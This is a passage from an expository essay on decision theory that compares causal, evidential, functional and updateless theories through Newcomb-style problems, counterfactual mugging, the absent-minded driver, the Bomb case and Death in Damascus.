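This is the table for Newcomb's problem with new labels, as Lewis pointed out in 1979. A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. In FDT's graph, a single output has arrows to both players' acts, so "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 and "defect" is worth $1,000. Both FDT agents therefore cooperate. EDT agents cooperate too, because cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

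An FDT agent can cooperate even if it isn't certain that the other player will match its choice. Suppose the other player runs the agent's computation with probability q, and otherwise her choice is independent of the agent's. The agent then cooperates if q is above one in a thousand, by the same calculation as in the Newcomb problem where the predictor might not have filled the box.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz proposes getting agents to cooperate by changing what they want. If you care about your twin's payoff as much as your own, cooperating is better whatever she does, so CDT recommends it. This works in the twin case and may describe how people come to cooperate. But it doesn't help a selfish agent, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this, partly because such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

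### When FDT agrees with CDT

If the only arrow from the output goes to the agent's own act, setting the output to a has the same effect as setting the act to a. All further changes happen through the act, so

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) = E(V | do(Act = a))

if we leave aside any observations that both agents make. The umbrella problem has a graph like this, because neither the weather nor anyone else is running your computation. So does Newcomb's Soda, where FDT recommends vanilla. This is the agreement with the old theory that the four-question method asks for, provided that the graph correctly shows when nothing else depends on the output.

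### Supposing that a sum has a different answer

FDT's rule requires the agent to suppose something mathematically impossible. A function has one output for a given input, so if FDT(P, G, x) is "one box", supposing that it is "both boxes" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*.

Conditional probability can't handle this on its own. The probability of S given F is the probability of both divided by the probability of F, so if you know that F is mathematically false, you are dividing by zero. Lewis's 1973 theory of conditionals doesn't help either, because it makes every counterpossible trivially true, and the agent needs some of them to be false.

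When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. Schwarz shows that if FDT agents reasoned this way, they would conclude that if FDT returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

We could stop the agent from drawing all these conclusions, but Schwarz argues that her probabilities would then be incoherent. She would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. That also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's mathematical foundation for CDT carries over to FDT.

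It is also unclear what else changes when we imagine FDT recommending a different act. Suppose it recommends one act in Newcomb's problem and another in some unrelated problem. If we imagine a different recommendation in Newcomb's problem, the recommendation in the unrelated problem might change too. An agent might then choose her act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the unrelated one.

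Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians worked out consequences of Fermat's last theorem being false before anyone knew it was true. An FDT agent also has an easier task, since she only has to ask how things like forecasts would change if her algorithm had a different output. But the mathematicians didn't know their supposition was false. An FDT agent in Newcomb's problem can be almost certain that she will take one box, and she still has to evaluate taking two.

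Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty in the FDT equation by taking the graph as given. They first wrote the rule with an operator that makes a mathematical statement true, but they couldn't define it, so they used Pearl's operator on a graph that already shows what depends on what. Pearl also explained how to infer causal graphs from observations and experiments, but nobody has explained how to infer graphs of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of FDT will require a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms.

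*Operationalizing FDT* suggests three ways to build the graph. The agent could start with probabilities for many mathematical facts and draw arrows based on which facts are informative about which others. This works only for facts she doesn't yet know, so she would need a way to forget the rest. She could instead use a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and go back to a stage before it had worked out the answer. Or she could measure how much an argument for one fact helps with an argument for another, which might work even for facts she already knows. One step of the resulting recipe still relies on intuition about which facts cause which.

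Logicians are also still working on counterpossibles in general, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), but FDT requires both a logic for these conditionals and probabilities for what would happen if their antecedents were true.

### Does the supposition have to be mathematical?

Schwarz asks why an FDT agent doesn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes". This supposition is false of her but possible, because other agents do take both boxes.

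Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this requires the same impossible supposition as before. The predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function, so if she imagines having another function, she must also imagine the predictor forecasting as though her actual function behaved like the new one.

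This reply is weaker when the predictor learns about the agent by examining her. If the agent had been a two-boxer, the predictor would have examined a two-boxer and left the box empty. Supposing this doesn't require any change to arithmetic. The hitchhiker can reason the same way about the driver who reads his face. In both cases, Schwarz's supposition gives the results FDT was meant to give.

Choosing what kind of agent to be gives a different result from FDT in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin who has no causal connection to you. Suppose someone on the far side of the universe happens to run the same computation as you. She would have been the same even if you had been another kind of agent, so by that reasoning you might as well defect. FDT recommends cooperating because, under FDT, you consider what would happen if the function had a different output everywhere it runs, including in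 her.

That broader supposition has its own drawback, which Schwarz illustrates with a case called *Procreation*. You are deciding whether to have children. Having them would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

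A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation is certain to decide alike, because having children would have made the first ancestor miserable and gained him nothing. If the generations only probably decide alike, the commenter argued, following FDT makes you more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the probabilistic version and saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in it. Under the narrower supposition, your father's choice stays as it was, and you can stay childless in this case too.

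Someone who wants to cooperate with a distant twin but doesn't want to have children for her father's sake needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* explores a theory that avoids impossible suppositions, but acknowledges that this theory, like FDT, still requires identifying which things in the world implement a given function.

### Scots, English and calculators

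MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that it is often impossible to identify whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and that most predictors wouldn't be. For example, a predictor might only ask where you are from, because Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two. Her forecast doesn't depend on your computation, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favor of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

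*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that FDT takes both boxes here and argues that this is correct, because your decision doesn't influence the forecast. Gloria would also take both boxes, as she does when Neal's predictor relies on birthplace and height. MacAskill is still right that FDT doesn't vindicate everyone who wants to take one box.

MacAskill's other examples are less clear. For example, the predictor might know how you acted in the past. If she saw you take one box in an identical problem, and the same computation produced that choice, her forecast depends on the computation even though she never ran it.

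The predictor doesn't have to simulate you in full. *Notes on can you control the past* argues that a predictor who reasons accurately about the result of your decision algorithm is implementing that algorithm in the relevant sense. Yudkowsky's example is the young Gauss, who knew that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one at a time. Similarly, a predictor can ignore the color of the walls if it doesn't affect what you decide.

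Methods of prediction range from asking for your nationality to running an exact copy of you. MacAskill argues that somewhere in this range, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. He imagines a process that influences people's choices and also the contents of the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes in this case. He then adds an agent who looks at the process and fills the box accordingly, and he presumes that FDT would now recommend taking only one. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that adding the agent doesn't change FDT's advice, since her forecast still doesn't depend on your decision.

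That answers the example, but not the worry about the range. A switch in advice is harmless if the two options are worth nearly the same at that point, as they are for EDT when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. It would be much stranger if a tiny change suddenly made one-boxing worth hundreds of thousands of dollars more, which could happen if sharing a computation is all or nothing. Yudkowsky avoids this for imperfect predictors by drawing an arrow with a probability of error from the computation to the forecast, but admits the reasoning is "somewhat ad-hoc".

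MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, but different algorithms if it means the same. Similarly, whether the predictor ran your algorithm might depend on how we choose to interpret her equipment.

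According to *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, the calculators depend on the same function under either interpretation, because both work out the correct sum and one then changes the sign. This is a good answer to the example, because if the sum were different, both displays would be too, whatever anyone took the minus sign to mean.

The objection also applies beyond the example of minus signs. On most accounts of computation, a complicated physical process runs many algorithms at once, because we can map its states onto theirs in many ways. MacAskill points out that some part of the American economy might match FDT's algorithm under one of these mappings. An agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too. To exclude such matches, FDT needs a rule about which mappings count. MacAskill concludes that without an account of its counterfactuals,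 FDT is less a decision theory than a "promissory note". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives up on defining in the abstract when two algorithms are the same, and also sets logical counterfactuals aside.

### How much of the class FDT solves

That is too harsh for problems where everyone agrees about the graph. Gloria values a decision-type d at Σ g(o | d) × u(o), where g comes from the mechanism. An FDT agent values the output d at

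Σ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = d)) × u(o)

If her graph correctly describes how the mechanism responds to her decision, the two probabilities are equal and she does as well as Gloria. So FDT solves the decision-determined problems for agents who have the right graph. CDT also needs a graph, but agents can use experiments to correct a causal graph. Nobody knows a comparable way to correct FDT's graph.

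Even given the graph, FDT loses to CDT on a problem in the class that CDT already solved. In the twin's dilemma, the other player is a copy of *whoever* is playing. Suppose instead that the other player always runs FDT, believes that she is facing her twin, and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. The other player would have cooperated with anyone, so the payoff depends only on what you do. The problem is therefore action-determined, and Gloria defects. The FDT agent can't defect, because she treats the other player's choice as depending on her own output.

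Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, in which someone punishes anybody who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. They consider this game unfair to FDT, and would compare FDT's result in it with a CDT agent's result in a version built around a copy of the CDT agent. They don't know how to construct such versions in general. They claim only that they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, and say they don't know whether FDT is the best possible theory.

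A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* sharpened the problem by letting the players know whom they might face. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma against programs that run timeless decision theory. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Each timeless program assigns equal probability to facing another timeless program and to facing yours.

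If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. A timeless program gets 2.5 on average if it cooperates, because half the time it meets another cooperator, but only 1 if it defects. So it cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submit a timeless program instead, everyone cooperates and you get 5, so even a timeless agent would submit the CDT program.

Yudkowsky replied that this game is outside the class. The theory was meant for problems that respond directly to your decision, while these opponents respond to how your decision depends on theirs. The opponents might also decide to defect against any CDT program, to give you a reason to submit a timeless one. Whether that threat works depends on which side settles its strategy first, which Yudkowsky listed as another open problem.

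## Updateless decision theory: choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

FDT recommends paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker sets aside the fact that he has already reached the city. Updateless decision theory makes this a general rule, on which an agent works out which policy looked best before she learned anything and then does her part of it. The case for the rule comes from problems where learning something true makes an agent do worse.

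### Two transparent boxes

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in if she forecast that, on seeing it, you would leave the $1,000. You see the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent now takes both too, because her choice is no evidence about something she can already see.

Gibbard and Harper used a similar case in 1978 to argue that turning down the extra money is absurd. Their subjects open the opaque box first and then decide whether to take the $1,000 too. Most find the box empty and take the $1,000. A few find a million dollars, and nearly all of these leave the $1,000, explaining that people who would take it don't become millionaires. But they will keep the million whatever they do next, so they are giving up $1,000 for nothing. EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $1,000 here, so a one-boxer who follows EDT can't complain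 that CDT makes people poor, because EDT makes them just as poor in this version. Gibbard and Harper concluded that irrational people will get rich if a predictor richly rewards them for being irrational.

Schwarz's *Poor one-boxers* similarly argues that one-boxers in the ordinary problem are richer because they get better options. With transparent boxes, you can see the options. Someone who leaves the $1,000 was usually choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone who takes everything was usually choosing between nothing and $1,000.

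Which options you get depends on how you would choose, though, so we can also compare complete plans. A *policy* says what to do for every observation you might make. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the four policies have these expected payoffs:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $900,000 |
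| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $100,100 |

CDT and EDT agents both end up with the third policy. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 only when the million is there. If the predictor instead based its prediction on what you would do if you saw an empty box, the best policy would be to leave the $1,000 when the other box is empty, so that you would rarely see an empty box.

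### Counterfactual mugging

People who leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem usually get a million dollars, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a person with the better policy can gain nothing from it.

Omega, a reliable predictor who never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay $100 after tails. You hadn't heard of the game before, and you will never meet Omega again.

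Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs $100 and gets you nothing. CDT and EDT agents both refuse.

They would both have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough, but their deadlines differ. Suppose Omega predicts you by scanning you and running the copy. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* works out what each agent would commit to, assuming that she never wonders whether she is the copy:

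| When the agent commits | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | pay | pay |
| After the scan, before learning how the coin landed | refuse | pay |
| After learning that it landed tails | refuse | refuse |

Once Omega has made the copy, a CDT agent's commitment can't affect what the copy does. An EDT agent still treats her commitment as evidence about the copy, so she is willing to commit to paying until she learns that the coin landed tails, which rules out the $10,000.

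### The wider class

When the coin lands heads, nobody asks you for anything, but your payoff depends on what you would have done after tails. The wider class therefore has to include problems whose outcomes may depend on what you would do under observations you never make. We define it as the class of problems in which your policy is the only fact about you that the mechanism can depend on.

If h(o | π) is the chance that the mechanism gives outcome o to an agent with policy π, each policy has a single expected payoff:

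Σ h(o | π) × u(o)

This is Gloria's sum with a policy in place of a decision-type. No agent can average more than the best policy does, by the same argument that showed nobody outperforms Gloria. The class contains every decision-determined problem, because any one decision is part of a policy. It excludes the Alphabetical Box, where two agents with the same policy can get different prizes. Finding the best policy can require many comparisons, since two possible acts and ten possible observations give 1,024 policies.

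Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed an algorithm for problems like these before Yudkowsky had published timeless decision theory. Dai asks you to imagine that you are a program, S, which receives an input X, containing all your memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, and it calls S at various points. If you aren't sure which program the world is, you assign a probability to each candidate. For each possible output Y, you consider how each candidate would run if S returned Y on input X, and you choose the output with the highest expected utility.

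The agent never revises the probabilities of the candidate programs. Her input only identifies which calls to S she is answering. Some programs never call S with that input and don't depend on her answer in any other way, so she can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero.

Counterfactual mugging can be written as a short program with a branch for each side of the coin. Suppose you start with $100. If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", the tails branch ends with $0 and the heads branch with $10,100, for an average of $5,050. If S returns "refuse", both branches end with $100. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, the same as before the toss, even though the input to S was "tails".

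In the notation used for the other theories, Dai's agent maximizes

E(V | S(x) = a)

As in FDT's rule, the observation x only identifies which output she is choosing. But FDT sets the output by intervening on a graph, while Dai prefers to condition on it, as EDT conditions on acts. Dai also needs to predict how a program would run if S had a different output, and assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to do this. This leaves the same gap as in FDT, which lacks a theory of counterpossibles.

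An updateless agent uses the same calculation when she carries out a plan as when she chooses it, so she is dynamically consistent, unlike the CDT agent in Newcomb Insurance.

### Two copies who must answer differently

Dai's first version doesn't solve the whole class. In 2010, Dai described a case in which Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

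Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on the input "1". That depends on what S returns on the input "2", which she doesn't know. If she thinks the other copy probably picks A, she picks B. But copy 2 can reason the same way about her, so they may both pick B. The rule has each copy choose her own output separately and doesn't coordinate the two choices.

Dai's repair was to choose the policy as a whole. There are four:

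| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy AA | A | A | $0 |
| Policy AB | A | B | $20 |
| Policy BA | B | A | $20 |
| Policy BB | B | B | $0 |

Each copy sets her number aside and works through this table. AB and BA are equally good, so she needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing whichever is listed first. Both copies run the same computation, so both choose AB. Each copy then looks at her number and takes the action that AB assigns to it.

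The revised theory, UDT 1.1, also prevents a less obvious failure. In an example from LessWrong, an agent sees how a coin landed and then chooses between $10 and $20. She knows that she gets nothing if she would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the first version, if she starts out expecting to take $10 after heads, she may take $10 after tails to match. Under UDT 1.1, she compares whole policies and finds that taking $20 either way is best.

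### When updating gives the same answer

Updating on evidence works well in nearly all ordinary decisions, so a theory without it had better give the same advice there. Suppose that what happens to you after each observation depends only on what you do after that observation. A policy's expected utility then splits into separate terms:

EU(π) = Σ P(x) × E(V | x, π(x))

P(x) is the prior probability of observing x, and E(V | x, π(x)) is the expected utility of following the policy after observing x. Each choice appears in only one term, so you can find the best policy by finding the best act for each observation separately. An agent who updates on x compares the same expected utilities without the factor P(x). That factor doesn't change which act is best, so she makes the same choices.

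Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, you state a probability that the next ball will be red, and you get a score that rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, four of the remaining nine are red, so someone who updates says 4/9. An updateless program chooses the policy with the best average score across every order in which the balls might come out. That policy also gives 4/9 after one red ball. The program behaves as though it had learned from the draws, although it never changes the probabilities it assigns to the possible orders.

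In counterfactual mugging, the expected utility doesn't split this way. Your choice after tails determines both whether you lose $100 in the tails term and whether you get $10,000 in the heads term. When you update on tails, you drop the heads term, even though it depends on your choice.

### The absent-minded driver

The split also requires that you don't make the same observation twice without knowing it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a problem where this condition fails even though it involves no predictor.

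A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. He is so absent-minded that he can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, he gets home with probability p × (1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

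4 × p × (1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

He sets off with this plan and comes to an intersection. On average, he reaches the second intersection on two trips out of three, so he might give himself a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 of being at the first. If a is that probability, his expected payoff now seems to be

a × (4p − 3p²) + (1 − a) × (4 − 3p)

because from the second intersection, continuing gets him 1 and exiting gets him 4. With a at 0.6, the best p is 1/3. So he wants to exit more often than he planned to, although his desires haven't changed and he always knew that he would come to an intersection.

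If he switched to 1/3, he would average only 1 per trip. He might also notice that changing p changes a, and keep adjusting each to fit the other until he settled at p = 4/9, which averages about 1.19. That is still less than the 4/3 he would have averaged by sticking to his plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein see this as a conflict between two plausible principles. One is that you needn't reconsider the best plan unless your information or desires change, and the other is that you should always maximize expected payoff given what you now believe. A commenter on Wei Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) traces the bad advice to double counting. A trip through both intersections involves two decisions but yields only one payoff, and the calculation at the intersection counts that payoff at both.

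In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, an economics paper with the same title, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. The driver controls only what he does at this intersection, so he should treat what he does at the other one as fixed. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3. He is then at the first intersection with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Continuing now is worth 2 at the first and 1 at the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. Exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 too, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by the same economists, repeats that the best decision when he plans is also the best when he acts.

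So step-by-step reasoning can support the best policy here, but Dai points out that it doesn't always identify that policy. In some problems, several choices pass the test at the intersection, but only one is the best plan. And if the driver can't randomize, neither of his choices passes. A driver who always continues is equally likely to be at either intersection, so exiting looks better, with an expected payoff of 2 against 1. A driver who always exits must be at the first intersection, so continuing once looks better. An updateless driver continues, because that is still the best plan.

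If the updateless driver can randomize, he chooses to exit on a third of his possible random inputs. He never needs to assign a probability to being at the first intersection. Dai found this unsatisfying, since a driver would seem to have some idea of where he is.

### Similar theories in philosophy

The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule in 2010, starting from agents who can bind themselves to plans. Under his *cohesive expected utility theory*, you should follow the plan with the highest expected utility by your initial credences, the probabilities you had before any evidence. Unlike McClennen's resolute choice, this doesn't require you to have adopted the plan in advance, so someone who first hears about Omega's coin after it has landed should still pay.

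Barnett's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, written with AI systems in mind, proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*. Barnett agrees with CDT that an agent should consider what her choice causes, but thinks it is wrong to ignore predictors and simulations. In the new theory, the agent chooses a policy, which can influence a prediction of what she will do. She could have had a different policy without any change to mathematics, so she doesn't have to suppose that a function has a different output from the one it has.

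The drawback is that she needs an account of when her policy came into existence. A policy can cause a forecast only if it existed before the forecast, so an agent who is choosing now has to regard herself as settling a policy that was already in place. Barnett also acknowledges that it seems odd for her to refuse to condition on some of what she has seen. He argues that this becomes a virtue when she has to give people reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker does.

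### Which prior?

A theory that evaluates policies by prior probabilities needs a prior. A comment on Nesov's post introduces "No-mega", who is as trustworthy as Omega and pays $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay Omega, without asking them anything or offering them a choice.

Let n be the probability that you will meet No-mega, and suppose that otherwise you will meet Omega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − n) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth n × $10,000. Paying is better if n is below about 33%. Once you meet Omega, you know that you haven't met No-mega, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that fact, so whether she pays depends on how likely each seemed before she had evidence of either.

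Another commenter describes the difficulty as a dilemma. If your prior dates from before you knew which being you would meet, it isn't clear why you should use it now that you know more. If it already reflects that you have met Omega and the coin landed tails, paying only loses you money. Someone replies that Omega acting alone is much more likely than No-mega also watching, so No-mega should hardly affect what you do. That is plausible, but it defends one particular prior without explaining why you should use a prior at all.

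The difficulty extends to mathematics. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π in place of the coin, and asks you for money if the digit is odd. You would pay only if you evaluated policies using a prior that is uncertain about the digit, because a prior that already includes the fact that it is odd gives you no reason to pay. So to apply the theory, you have to specify how much arithmetic the prior includes.

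Updateless theory finds the best policy in every problem of the wider class if your prior matches the chances in that problem. But you can't work out what that prior is from your present beliefs, which are all that CDT and EDT need. This may not be a serious problem for an agent whose designer gave it a prior, but it isn't obvious that people have one.

### The Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called *Bomb*, and it applies to updateless theory too. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay that defends FDT, uses a modified version in which you must take one of two boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs you $100. Left is free but may contain a bomb, which you can check before choosing. A highly accurate predictor has forecast what you would do if you found a bomb and what you would do if you didn't. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted that you would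 take Right in either case. You find a bomb, and if you take Left, you will burn to death.

FDT recommends Left. Suppose the predictor errs with probability e, and you would pay up to L dollars to avoid burning to death. Always taking Left costs you e × L dollars on average, because you find a bomb only when the predictor errs. Taking Right whenever you find a bomb costs (1 − e) × $100 on average. If L is ten billion, always taking Left is better if the predictor errs less than about once in a hundred million predictions.

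To MacAskill, this is clearly the wrong advice, because you can see the bomb and could save your life for $100. The essay's reply is that someone with the better policy almost never sees a bomb, so it's unfair to judge the policy only by the case where she does. That would be like criticizing everyone who takes a fair-coin bet that wins $100 or loses $10, after stipulating that the coin will land on the losing side. But a gambler has to bet without knowing how the coin will land, whereas you choose after seeing the bomb. The comparison works only if what you have seen shouldn't affect your choice, which MacAskill denies.

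The essay also argues that the case adds only higher stakes to counterfactual mugging, and that CDT has counterexamples of its own, such as a game adapted from the philosopher Jack Spencer. Box 3 contains $40, and Boxes 1 and 2 contain $100 between them. If the predictor forecasts that the agent will take Box 3, Boxes 1 and 2 get $50 each. Otherwise, all $100 goes into whichever of the two the predictor forecasts that the agent won't take. A CDT agent never takes Box 3, because whatever she believes about the forecast, she expects at least $50 from either Box 1 or Box 2. She takes one of those and almost always finds it empty. Suppose that before the predictor makes a forecast, someone offers her $10 not to play. She expects that she would pick an empty box, so she accepts the $10, although she could have played and taken the $40.

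With different prizes, the same reasoning leads her to choose burning to death over entering a room where she could have taken a cookie. A CDT agent would do this every time, whereas an FDT agent burns only when a predictor errs. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects FDT because of its worst result and accepts CDT by default, but it doesn't make taking the bomb easier to accept.

Threats work similarly. LessWrong's example is Alice, who says she will hunt down and beat up Bob if he steals from her. He steals something small, and carrying out the threat would now only make her worse off. Standard game theory treats carrying it out as irrational, but updateless theory recommends it if Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats. In Parfit's coconut story, updateless theory can therefore recommend, as Gauthier originally did, that the islander refuse and die.

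Gauthier's less demanding view lets an agent abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than never having made it. In the transparent problem, she leaves the $1,000 because she has a million dollars that she wouldn't otherwise have had. In the Bomb case, she pays the $100. She also refuses to pay Omega after tails, so she gives up the $4,950 that a commitment to pay would have been worth before the toss.

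### Paying after the coin has landed

Some people who pay Omega say that they want to be the sort of person who pays. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines Omega telling you after heads that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay after tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays, and you can only be that person if you do pay after tails. Parfit's distinction between dispositions and acts also applies here, because after tails you can't gain anything from being someone who pays.

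Intuitions also vary with how people imagine the case. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky thinks most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of life and often asked such questions. They might be right to pay, but they may also be thinking of their future meetings with Omega, which Nesov's case rules out.

A symmetric version gives the payer a stronger argument. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay both ways gain $9,900, and people who would refuse both ways gain nothing. In the original case, someone who refuses after tails can say she is $100 better off than someone who pays. Here, she is worse off however the coin lands. A causal decision theorist can still answer that paying won't change what Omega has already predicted.

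You could also pay without giving up updating, by the same kind of reasoning that leads Neal's CDT agent to take one box. Suppose Omega predicts your choice by running a conscious simulation of you, and does so only when the coin lands heads. Then you may be that simulation when Omega asks you for $100. If you give this a 50% chance and care about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, even after you have heard "tails". As in Newcomb's problem, this argument fails if Omega can predict your choice without creating a mind that you might be.

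A compromise is also possible between updating on everything and updating on nothing. An agent makes many decisions over her life, in many situations, and they are all hers partly because they serve common purposes. They shouldn't work against each other, so we can at least reject a policy if another one is better from the standpoint of every situation she might be in. Suppose that after tails she cares only about money in the world where the coin landed tails, and after heads only about money in the world where it landed heads:

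| | Worth in the tails world | Worth in the heads world |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, either version | $0 | $0 |
| Pay, original version | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay, symmetric version | $9,900 | $9,900 |

She may refuse in the original version because neither policy is better in both worlds, but she should pay in the symmetric version because paying is better in both.

If she cares about money in both worlds however the coin has landed, and weights the worlds by their prior probabilities, she is an ordinary updateless agent and pays in the original version too. If every fact she learns changes which world she cares about, she is close to an agent who updates on everything. On this view, people who disagree about paying Omega may agree about the evidence but disagree about whether money in a world that turned out not to be real matters to them. Nobody has fully worked out this view, and an agent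 who adopts it still has to specify which facts affect what she cares about, which may be no easier than choosing a prior.

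## Death in Damascus: choices that undermine themselves

A two-boxer can dismiss CDT's losses in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people. This reply doesn't cover problems in which CDT's advice changes as soon as you start to follow it. In these problems, a CDT agent who makes up her mind will think, by CDT's own standard, that she has chosen wrongly.

### An appointment with Death

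Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. Death has an appointment with you tomorrow, and you would like to miss it. He is extremely good at predicting where people will be, and he has already chosen whether to wait in Aleppo or Damascus. Suppose that surviving is worth 1,000 to you and dying is worth 0:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 |
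| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If q is your probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying in Aleppo is worth 1,000 × (1 − q) and going to Damascus is worth 1,000 × q. CDT recommends going if q is above one half. But because Death predicts so well, q is close to your probability that you will stay. The more you lean towards staying, the more CDT favours going, and once you have settled on going, it recommends staying. Under EDT, both options are worth about 0.

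CDT's advice therefore depends on what you expected to do before you started deliberating. Podgorski (2022) notes in *Tournament Decision Theory* that someone who knows he would probably stay at home out of laziness would have a reason to travel. Joyce objects that such evidence shouldn't decide the matter, since you can overturn it just by choosing. Some philosophers go further and deny that you can assign probabilities to your own options while you are choosing among them. If they are right, CDT has no value of q to use.

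When two options are equally bad, it may not matter that a theory wavers between them. But suppose that your friends live in Aleppo, so that being there is worth an extra 100 whether you live or die:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

Most people now think you should stay. Pruss (2025), in *More decision theory stuff*, gives an argument that applies here. If you should be indifferent between two options, and one of them then gains a guaranteed bonus, you should take that one. CDT recommends staying only if q, your probability of staying, is below 55%, the point at which the expected value of staying (1,100 − 1,000 × q) equals that of leaving (1,000 × q).

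### The Psychopath Button

The philosopher Andy Egan raised this kind of objection in 2007 with several cases, including the *Psychopath Button*. You can press a button that kills every psychopath. You would prefer a world without psychopaths, but you care much more about staying alive. You think you probably aren't a psychopath, but that almost no one except a psychopath would press the button.

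| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose your probability of being a psychopath is 0.95 if you press and 0.05 if you don't. If p is your probability of pressing, your overall probability of being a psychopath is

0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

The causal expected utility of pressing is then

10 − 100 × (0.05 + 0.9p) = 5 − 90p

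while not pressing is always worth 0.

| Probability that you will press | Probability that you are a psychopath | Value of pressing under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5 |
| 1/18 | 10% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | −40 |
| 1 | 95% | −85 |

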